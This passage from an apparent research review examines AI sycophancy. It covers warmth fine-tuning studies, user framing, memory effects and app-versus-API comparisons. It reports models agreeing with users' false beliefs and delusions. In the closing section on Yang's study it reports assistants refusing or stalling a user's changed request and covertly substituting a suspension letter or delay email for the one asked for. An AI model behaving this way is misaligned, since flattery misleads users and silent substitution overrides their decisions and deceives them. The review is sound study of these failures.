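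Differences in stakes explain less, because the stakes were low in every study. Quiz participants earned £0.10 a question, the investor and embassy scenarios were imaginary, and the trust game paid a small bonus. No participant risked their own savings or health on a friendly chatbot's advice. The evidence is therefore weakest for decisions where overreliance would do the most harm.

Sample size explains much of the remaining disagreement between the quiz and the trust game. With 199 people, the quiz result could reach significance only if the warm chatbot nearly doubled the odds of agreement, so the estimate probably exaggerates the true effect. It is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.75. For the trust game, the margin runs from about −0.11 to 0.11. The two experiments measured different behaviour, but a true effect of around 0.1 would be compatible with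 both.

An effect of that size seems more plausible than a doubling of the odds. In the quiz, people would then agree with about 38% of the warm chatbot's wrong answers instead of 34%, and probably with a few more of its right answers. Detecting such a difference reliably would require responses to more than 2,000 wrong answers in each style, but the quiz provided about 300.

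## Whether making a model warmer makes it more sycophantic

Researchers who varied an AI's manner kept its answers the same, but training a model to be friendlier may change the answers too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer and compared their mistakes before and after. The warmer models made more mistakes, especially when the user stated a false belief or sounded sad. Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how much of the increase is due to warmth and how much to the retraining itself.

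### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. They sorted these into types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and harmful requests that ChatGPT had refused, and sampled each type equally. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to preserve all the facts, add little length, and avoid emojis. It also had to write as if to a trusted friend, use "we", offer reassurance, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings.

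The team fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The team did not instruct the models to agree with users or to give facts less weight.

To measure warmth, the team used GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate whether a reply was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". By this measure, replies became much warmer during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the team compared each original model with the version trained for two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

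Both versions of each model then answered four sets of questions:

- **TriviaQA:** general-knowledge questions (500)
- **TruthfulQA:** questions that invite a common misconception (500)
- **MedQA:** medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative (500)
- **Disinfo:** prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories (125).

The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team checked a sample of its marks against human judgments.

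### The extra mistakes

The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The estimated average increase, adjusted for differences between tests and between models, was 7.43 points.

The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example. Most models will answer that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

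The team also asked the same questions with a wrong answer attached, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the warm and the original models made more mistakes on these versions, but the warm models' error rate rose more, to 11 percentage points above the originals'.

That figure includes mistakes the warm models would have made anyway. In the same analysis, they made 6.8 points more errors than the originals on plain questions, where there was no belief to agree with. The 6.8 is also the simple average of the four tests, while the 7.43 comes from the statistical model. So only about four of the 11 points come from the user's false belief. The warm models were more sycophantic in this experiment, but the increase in ordinary errors was larger.

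According to the abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals, but the average increase was below that range for plain questions and barely reached it for questions with a false belief. These averages combine five models and four tests, so the larger increases must come from particular models on particular kinds of question. In the paper's chart of accuracy losses, the scale runs to 25 points for Qwen-32b but only 6 for GPT-4o. Thirty points is therefore a bad case, and about seven extra wrong answers per hundred plain questions is a better estimate of what usually happened.

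In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which is slightly different from a drop of up to 30 percentage points. A model that falls from 90% right to 60% right has lost 30 percentage points, but a third of its accuracy. They also wrote that warm chatbots are 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. If this is the same comparison as the 11-point gap, the original models gave wrong answers to a little over a quarter of the questions with a false belief attached, and the warm models to nearly two fifths.

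### When the user sounds sad, close or deferential

The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model, or reasons for asking. This table gives the difference in error rates between the warm and original models.

| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.43 pp |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.87 pp |
| Sadness | 11.9 pp |
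| High or low stakes | 7.42 pp |
| A relationship with the model (average of three) | 6.55 pp |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 pp |
| A false belief | 11 pp |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 pp |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single context, widening the gap by 60%. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to it.

Closeness made no significant difference either, though it should have made the problem worse if a friendly model simply won't contradict a friend. When users expressed admiration or deference, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. This was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but with eight contexts compared, one result at this level could easily be chance. We also can't tell from the average whether the gap narrowed because the warm model improved or because the original got worse.

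Models that haven't been trained to be warmer also react to a user's emotions. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven ordinary models Reddit posts by people about their own conduct. In one, a juror who recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college said nothing about it and pushed for a conviction. Each model judged each post once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as a message from the user. When replying to the user, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama) of the criticisms they had made of the narrator.

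Telling the model that the user had been feeling lonely increased this by a further 12.9 points on average. Mentioning distress increased it by 10.3 points and mentioning joy by 7.8, so the models were also more lenient with happy users. Comparing each model with itself avoids having to decide who was in the wrong, but it can't distinguish sycophancy from tact, since someone might reasonably tell a lonely friend part of the truth now and the rest later.

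The evidence on factual questions is less consistent. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions and gave the questions to two small models and retrained versions of those models. The models became slightly less sycophantic but did worse on medical reasoning in most cases. One model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. The effect of sadness might differ in larger models or depend on how the user expresses it.

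### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it is learning, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further tests to see whether something other than warmth could explain the mistakes.

Warm and original models scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also refused harmful requests about equally often. The one exception was Llama-8b, the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The larger models evidently kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably when they answered in their own words. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for reassurance or vagueness, so they may be bad at revealing this kind of problem. In either case, a developer who ran only the standard tests would conclude that nothing was wrong.

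Answer length explained very little of the increase in errors. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most informative control was "cold" fine-tuning. The researchers rewrote the same ChatGPT replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the questions. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This suggests that the warm models' higher error rates came from training for warmth, not from fine-tuning on these conversations in general.

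However, the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. A direct and concise style may itself improve answers, which could hide damage from the retraining. Llama-70b became more accurate after cold training. The cold version of GPT-4o was also trained more gently than the warm one, because it became unstable at the same learning rate. The gentler training would also tend to leave it less damaged.

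In the last control, the team put the warmth instructions into a system prompt for the same three models instead of retraining them. Accuracy often fell again, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. But the effects were generally smaller than those of fine-tuning and less consistent across models and tests. Damage from retraining can't explain these drops, because the models themselves were unchanged.

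Shi and colleagues also found that warm system prompts have mixed effects on accuracy. The same warmth instructions reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. They halved Llama-8b's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, probably because the long prompt led it to work through the problems. So a warm prompt can change accuracy for reasons that have little to do with its warmth.

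Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small open models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often with the user's opinions. The other four showed no such increase, and in the largest of them, GPT-OSS 20B, agreeable characters agreed less. Most models also agreed less often when playing a character than when not playing one. Llama-8b, for example, had an average sycophancy score of 5% with a character and 36% without one. An agreeable character may therefore be more sycophantic than a quarrelsome one but less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant.

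### Retraining without added warmth

A better control is to train a model on the original ChatGPT replies with no change of tone. Shi and colleagues did this in October 2026. They drew a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm versions.

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. On the three question sets that both teams scored for accuracy (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), the models lost an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the chatty training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests, not warmth.

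This seriously challenges the Oxford result for small models. Llama-8b, which both teams used, was also the model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment, so it seems easy to damage. The challenge is weaker for the larger models, which stayed accurate after cold training on the same conversations. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, so their retraining was more likely to do damage. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would be the best way to settle the question.

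Their experiment provides almost no evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. In their sycophancy test, the models had to choose between two answers, and before any retraining they chose the sycophantic one about 95% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase that rate.

Another of their results points the other way. When they trained the models on a smaller dataset that better matched the tests, warm training left TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA scores within about three points of the original models' scores. But all three models did worse on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, losing 23, 9 and 13 points. The test had only 125 questions and its results varied a good deal in their other experiments, so I wouldn't rely on it much. Still, one would expect this kind of loss if warmth made models more accommodating without making them less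 knowledgeable.

In an informal follow-up, another researcher collected 2,500 real user questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and trained models on several versions of the answers, including ordinary replies as a control. The researcher then tested the models in a ten-step conversation with a simulated user who became more and more deluded. The warm model went along with the delusions more than the control did, and a cold model went along with them less. This suggests that warmth increases at least this kind of sycophancy beyond the effect of retraining alone.

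The difference was modest, though, and came from only nine conversation scripts. The researcher read the transcripts and found the models more alike than different. When a user described following whispered guidance and holding rituals under a full moon, both the warm model and the control were encouraging.

The same researcher had trouble reproducing the Oxford test of false beliefs. Stating a wrong answer corrected the model's mistakes about as often as it caused new ones. The replication used different code and data, which may explain the difference. The researcher also noticed some odd questions in TruthfulQA. For example, when asked what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, a model can be marked wrong for mentioning the superstition about bad luck. A chatty model might mention the superstition more often without endorsing it.

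### Why warmth might bring agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and sycophancy from people. People who want to seem kind often soften a criticism, tell a white lie or let a mistake pass, so warm language tends to appear alongside a reluctance to contradict in the human writing that models learn from. Training a model to use warmer language may therefore also make it more reluctant to contradict users, even if every training example is accurate.

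Training on people's ratings could strengthen the connection if raters reward pleasantness over correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues offer both as possible explanations but tested neither.

A simpler explanation is that a warm opening affects the rest of the reply. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, and "You're right" follows "I'm so sorry you're feeling that way" more naturally than "That's false" does. The informal follow-up offers some support for this. A model trained on replies that began with a compliment but were otherwise unchanged became only slightly worse at resisting delusions. Instructing a model to give compliments had a much stronger effect, perhaps because the model then wrote the rest of the reply to match. Adding emojis to the training replies had no clear effect.

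Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for the connection between warmth and sycophancy inside a model. As a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over examples that show a trait, then subtract the average over examples that don't, to get a direction that represents the trait. They can add this direction to the internal state to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait.

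In Llama 2 7B, an older model, the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlapped. Weakening the sycophancy direction lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Strengthening the warmth direction raised the warmth score to 66.0 and left the sycophancy score almost unchanged at 84.5.

The first result is what you'd expect if warmth and sycophancy are linked. The second doesn't show that warmth causes sycophancy, but the model was already so sycophantic that it had little room to become more so. Ogasawara and colleagues then separated the two directions mathematically. This let them reduce sycophancy to 51.5 while keeping warmth at 43.0, compared with a warmth of 30.0 when they combined the two original directions. So part of the link can be removed, though the model still ended up less warm than it began.

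### What the training meant by warmth

The instructions for rewriting replies asked for validation of the user's feelings, so it is unsurprising that the trained models validated people. A critic could say that the experiment found sycophancy because it had trained the models to be slightly sycophantic.

But the instructions were about feelings, not factual claims, and GPT-4o had to keep the facts unchanged. The models nevertheless extended the behavior to facts. The objection also doesn't explain the extra mistakes on trivia questions where the user had expressed no feeling or belief.

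The experiment doesn't show which part of the warm style caused the harm, so its results may not apply to kinds of warmth that don't require validation, such as humour, patience or using someone's name.

GPT-4o may also have softened some facts when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 preserved the facts, as many as 6% of the whole set could have altered them, and the models would have learned from those replies.

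Measures of social sycophancy often count warmth itself as a fault. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies so that they showed the writer had listened. Almost every rewritten reply then counted as validating or as more positive, which raised its measured social sycophancy. An experiment that made a model warmer and used such a measure would find more sycophancy almost by definition. The Oxford experiment mostly avoids this problem because it counted wrong answers, and a warm tone doesn't by itself make an answer wrong.

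### Newer models

All five of the Oxford models date from 2024. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models from 2026 and scored sycophancy separately from empathy. Their example is a user who believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A model that agrees is sycophantic, and one that lectures the user on physics and ignores the humiliation fails on empathy. The empathy score measures whether a model acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions. A good reply says that the Earth is round and that being humiliated is painful.

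Another AI plays the user over five messages and pushes back when the model disagrees. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in between 26.2% of conversations (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Grok 4.6 was also the coldest model, failing on empathy 26.4% of the time, while the other seven failed 5.5% of the time or less. GPT-6-Astra's results suggest that a model can resist sycophancy without being cold. It was sycophantic in 27.4% of conversations, almost as few as Grok, and failed on empathy only 0.9% of the time.

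Pulipaka and colleagues then changed the system prompt. One version told the models to prioritise accuracy, and another told them to be just as firm but with proportionate warmth.

| | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, fails on empathy | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
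| GPT-6-Astra, fails on empathy | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but all eight also failed more often on empathy. The prompt asked for a neutral tone as well as accuracy, which may explain some of the coldness but probably not all of it, because a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models colder.

The combined prompt reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it, without making them colder. The accuracy prompt reduced it by 5 to 18 points more than the combined prompt did. Asking for warmth therefore seems to add some sycophancy even in 2026, but much less than the ordinary prompt suggests. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the combined prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

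The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. This makes the test deliberately hard and particularly unfair to that model, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. The test also differs from the Oxford experiment because Pulipaka and colleagues changed the models' instructions, not their training. The results therefore can't show whether training a 2026 model to be warmer would make it less accurate.

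### Chat apps and direct access

Researchers usually test models through an API, a direct connection for software developers, while most of the public uses an app or website. Companies add instructions and features to these products, often to make conversations more pleasant. If warmth increases sycophancy, these products might be more sycophantic than the same models tested through an API.

In November 2026, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same Reddit posts about personal conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through two access modes for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They scored how often a model validated the user, softened its criticism, accepted the user's framing, or told both sides of the same conflict that they were right.

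| | Direct access | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

On average across the four kinds of sycophancy, three of the apps were more sycophantic than the same models accessed directly, and DeepSeek's was less so. The differences mostly held when the researchers repeated the app tests, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

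Klem and Peters suggest that instructions promoting warmth may be responsible, and cite the Oxford experiment in support. Their comparison can't show this because they didn't measure how warm the replies were or vary warmth on its own. An app may also have different safety rules, memory features or ways of choosing which model answers, and the researchers couldn't see or switch off most of these. They say they can't attribute the difference to any particular feature.

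Three of their four measures also count warmth as sycophancy. An app that softened its criticism would score worse even if its verdict stayed the same. The fourth measure is better because the model had to give a verdict with no explanation, which left no room for a friendly tone. On this measure, ChatGPT told both sides they were in the right 24.2 points more often in the app than through direct access. But DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of conflicts through direct access and only 43.0% in its app.

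The ChatGPT result shows that something about an app can change a model's judgment as well as its manner. The DeepSeek result shows that the change can go in the other direction, though nobody outside the company knows whether its app is less warm. A company could test whether its instructions about tone affect the model's judgment by running its app with and without them and counting how often the verdict changes.

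## How the user's framing of the relationship changes the model's answers

Users also shape the relationship through what they write, and a model's answer may change in response. When Maria asks about Toronto, four things about her message could matter:

- who believes that Toronto is further north, such as Maria herself, a friend or an expert
- her status relative to the AI, for instance if she says that she teaches geography, or that the AI knows best
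- how close to the AI she says she feels
- their history, such as months of conversations that the assistant can draw on.

Researchers often change several aspects of the framing at once. For example, "My friend, who is an expert, says it's Toronto" attributes the belief to someone else, presents that person as an expert, and mentions a friendship, though not one with the AI.

### Whose belief it is

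Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 42,608 factual questions to 14 open-weight models. Each model answered every question without a suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion, and with a wrong one. The suggestions had 21 wordings. Some expressed the user's own view, with varying confidence or expertise, and others credited the answer to a friend, an expert friend, an unknown expert, an article or ChatGPT.

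Many tests of sycophancy count only how often a model changes its answer, which lumps corrected mistakes together with new ones. Seo and colleagues counted them separately. These are averages over the 14 models and nine topics:

| Model's answer without a suggestion | User's suggestion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 19.5% became wrong |
| Right | Right | 4.5% became wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 52.8% became right |
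| Wrong | Wrong | 9.6% became right |

A model that ignored its users' suggestions would avoid the new mistakes in the first row but lose the corrections in the third. Those corrections help the user less than they appear to, because the user already had the right answer. The model's agreement also gives the user little reason to feel more confident if it often agrees with wrong suggestions too.

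The wording that reduced accuracy the most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Attributing X to an unknown expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 percentage points. Seo and colleagues conclude that presenting an opinion as shared with the model increases sycophancy the most.

However, that wording also changes the question. If someone tells you that "we" think it's Toronto and then asks what "we" think, "Toronto" is an accurate report of what they said. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply be continuing the scenario. They also tested a wording that kept "We think" but asked what "you" think. On the hardest questions, when the suggested answer was correct, accuracy was 70% with the full "we" wording and between 50% and 52% with the mixed wording and plain "I think". So most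 of the effect seems to come from asking what "we" think, not from any sense of being on the same team.

The model's answers also depended on how sure the user sounded. "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive wording, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy is higher when users make a statement than when they ask a question, and higher still when they express conviction. *SWAY* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments in which first-person wording also increased sycophancy.

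In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer, attributed either to the user ("I am a professor" and "I believe") or to a third party with the same credentials ("they believe"). All seven models agreed with the wrong answer more often when it was phrased in the first person, by 13.6% on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat "I believe" as a direct appeal and "they believe" as a detached report.

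Seo and colleagues' results don't fit this neatly. In their experiment, a wrong answer misled models more when it came from an unknown expert than when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. One possible reason is that the expert "said" the answer was X, which sounds firmer than a user who only "thinks" it is. The experiments also tested different models. Wang and colleagues' seven included OPT and Pythia, early models that weren't trained to be assistants. Together, the experiments don't support a general rule that models defer more to first-person claims than to third-person ones.

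### One false claim, asked three ways

Suppose Maria has heard somewhere that Toronto is further north than Milan. She could write:

- "Is Toronto further north than Milan?"
- "I think Toronto is further north than Milan. Is it?"
- "My friend thinks Toronto is further north than Milan. Is it?"

The evidence suggests that the second version is riskier than the first. All 14 models that Seo and colleagues tested were less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer than when the user made no suggestion. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time when the user simply stated it, while random guessing among four options would match it 25% of the time.

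The difference may still be small for Maria's question, especially if the model is good at geography. Wrong suggestions overturned 43.8% of the right answers that models had given unaided on the questions Seo and colleagues classed as hardest, and 12.2% on the easiest.

Much of the effect may also come from mentioning the wrong answer at all. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's stance from the answer the user named, and found that for short factual answers, naming the answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Maria's neutral version already mentions the false claim, so adding "I think" might change little. Seo and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two effects, because their neutral questions didn't contain the wrong answer.

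The evidence doesn't show whether "my friend thinks" is safer than "I think". Wang and colleagues' result suggests that it is, but their third parties were strangers with a stated level of expertise. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers from a friend and from "I think" each lowered average accuracy by at most 16 points, the drop for the unknown expert, so either could be worse than the other.

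### Status, closeness and openness to disagreement

Claims of status had little effect on factual answers. Seo and colleagues tested prompts that included either "I will be evaluating your response", which puts the user above the AI, or "I always trust AI expertise", which puts the AI above the user. Average accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between them. The same was true of users who claimed relevant expertise, unrelated expertise or none. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, changing the user from a beginner to an advanced expert shifted any model's sycophancy by at most 4.4%.

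Earlier researchers had found that authority matters more. Seo and colleagues point out that those studies often used questions open to dispute, such as who the father of physics is, where deferring to an expert may be reasonable. A single sentence is also a weak way to establish rank. "I will be evaluating your response" might make a model more deferential or more careful, and these effects could cancel each other out.

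There is less evidence on how closeness affects the model's answers. "My friend said" describes the user's friendship with someone else, and "we" may only change the question. In the *Nature* study, closeness made no significant difference to the warm models' extra errors. But nobody in these experiments had spent months confiding in the model, and telling a model you feel close to it may differ from having a long history with it.

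The user's apparent willingness to hear disagreement may matter more than rank. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that a model might wrongly endorse, and varied how receptive the user sounded. Across 14 models, replies were inappropriately agreeable 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed very open to it. They wrote a new message for each case instead of rewording one claim, so the messages may have differed in other ways too. But the 20-point gap suggests it may be worth telling an assistant that you want to hear objections.

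### Asking for relationship advice

On personal questions, the user's framing is often most of the information the model has. For *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected 300 dilemmas about romantic relationships from social media and wrote eight versions of each, making 2,400 prompts. In one dilemma, the user still feels jealous even though their partner keeps reassuring them.

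Choi and colleagues sent eight versions of the user's message to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then followed each reply with "Are you sure?" Four versions presented the problem as a statement, a conditional ("If I still feel jealous…"), a question ("Should I stop feeling this way?") or an order beginning "Tell me if". The other four used the same grammatical moods but presupposed that the user's position was correct.

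Mood made no systematic difference. This needn't conflict with the finding that statements bring more sycophancy than questions, because all four open versions left the user undecided. Presupposing that the user was right mattered more, mainly for GPT-5 Mini after the follow-up. Averaging the human raters' scores across the four moods gives these rates of accepting the user's framing:

| | Open prompt | Prompt presupposing the user is right |
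|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, first reply | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini, after "Are you sure?" | 67% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, first reply | 50% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after "Are you sure?" | 58% | 60% |

The automated judge that Choi and colleagues chose for this measure gave a conflicting result. Its scores for GPT-5 Mini after the follow-up showed less acceptance when the prompt presupposed that the user was right (58%) than when it didn't (68%). The apparent effect of perspective therefore depends on the scorer.

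Choi and colleagues also conclude that models increasingly accept users' premises and affirm their ethical stance as a conversation continues, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in about 22% of first replies and 17% of second ones, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 34%. Excessive reassurance fell in both models, from 55% to 39% in GPT-5 Mini. The second replies also followed a single "Are you sure?", which is a poor substitute for a long conversation because it questions the model's advice without adding anything to the user's side of the story.

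### Memory and user profiles

When an assistant has memory, a user's earlier words can affect an answer even if the new message doesn't mention them. The assistant's software stores facts and opinions from past conversations and adds some of them to later requests. If Maria once said that Canada is practically the Arctic, the software might add that remark to her question about Toronto.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of such systems, distinguishes this problem from the proper use of memory. Maria's tastes should affect a restaurant recommendation but not an answer about a city's latitude. *PersistBench* (2026) similarly counts a reply as sycophantic when stored beliefs or attributes influence an answer that should be independent of them.

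*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied memory using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

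Each model answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, or with a short profile that a model had distilled from those conversations.

| | Sycophantic with no background | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 pp | +45 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 pp | +33 pp |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 pp | +16 pp |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 pp | not significant |
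| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

When given a profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro spared the user any blame in about three quarters of its replies, up from under a third. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the full conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, developers might be able to reduce the effect by changing the instruction while keeping the memory.

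Some models also became more sycophantic when given conversations unrelated to the user. Sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the apparent effect of familiarity may come simply from the longer text.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate these causes using invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A different user's profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated science and maths questions lowered agreement by 1.45 points. The matching profile made all 14 models more agreeable, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

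This is good evidence that information about the user can increase a model's agreement beyond the effect of extra text. It probably overstates how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers wrote each message to elicit agreement with that particular user. Real profiles contain a lot that is irrelevant to the user's next question.

Personal information can also make a model more willing to disagree. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models random descriptions of users' personalities and circumstances. When users asked for advice, the models comforted them more but also challenged their view of the problem more often. In debates, the models became more open to the user's position. On factual questions, personal details had no systematic effect.

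Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the model's role, arguing that it acts as an adviser in the first case and a social peer in the second. But the role changed along with the task. Knowing that someone is anxious gives an adviser a reason to question how that person sees a problem, but it has no bearing on whether biofuels reduce emissions. Testing the role itself would require giving a model the same question and profile, and calling it an adviser in one version and a friend in the other.

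### When the model holds on to an earlier version of the user

A model's picture of the user can also make it less compliant. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its understanding of the user, built up over past exchanges, override the user's current request without their authorisation. This differs from sycophancy, in which the assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now.

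The distinction matters mostly for decisions. Neither Maria's old opinion nor her new one should change the model's answer to a question of fact. But if she has changed her mind about selling her house, the model should normally follow her current instruction.

In Yang's first test, six models each spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether the company had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the discussion, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models, including Claude, the same requests without the earlier discussion, they wrote all 130 letters.

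Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider. A human colleague might do the same after ten rounds of argument in the other direction, especially since the executive gave no reason for the change. Other models interfered less openly. Of the 197 letters the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or conciliatory phrases. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the email announced a pause or delay instead.

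To see how people respond to such behaviour, Yang recruited 360 Americans for an imaginary investment. They put $10,000 into a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew money, and all the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant then followed one of six scripts:

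| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Questioned it without citing them | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
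| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

In the last group, the letter kept the investment pending instead of cancelling it. Participants could read the full letter before sending it, and 45 of the 60 sent it. They were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had complied.

Some of them may have been persuaded, and others may not have noticed. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted a suspension and 11 still wanted to cancel. But even when the assistant complied, 26 of 60 people afterwards preferred a suspension, so many participants evidently had no firm view about this invented investment. People might read a letter about their own $10,000 more carefully.

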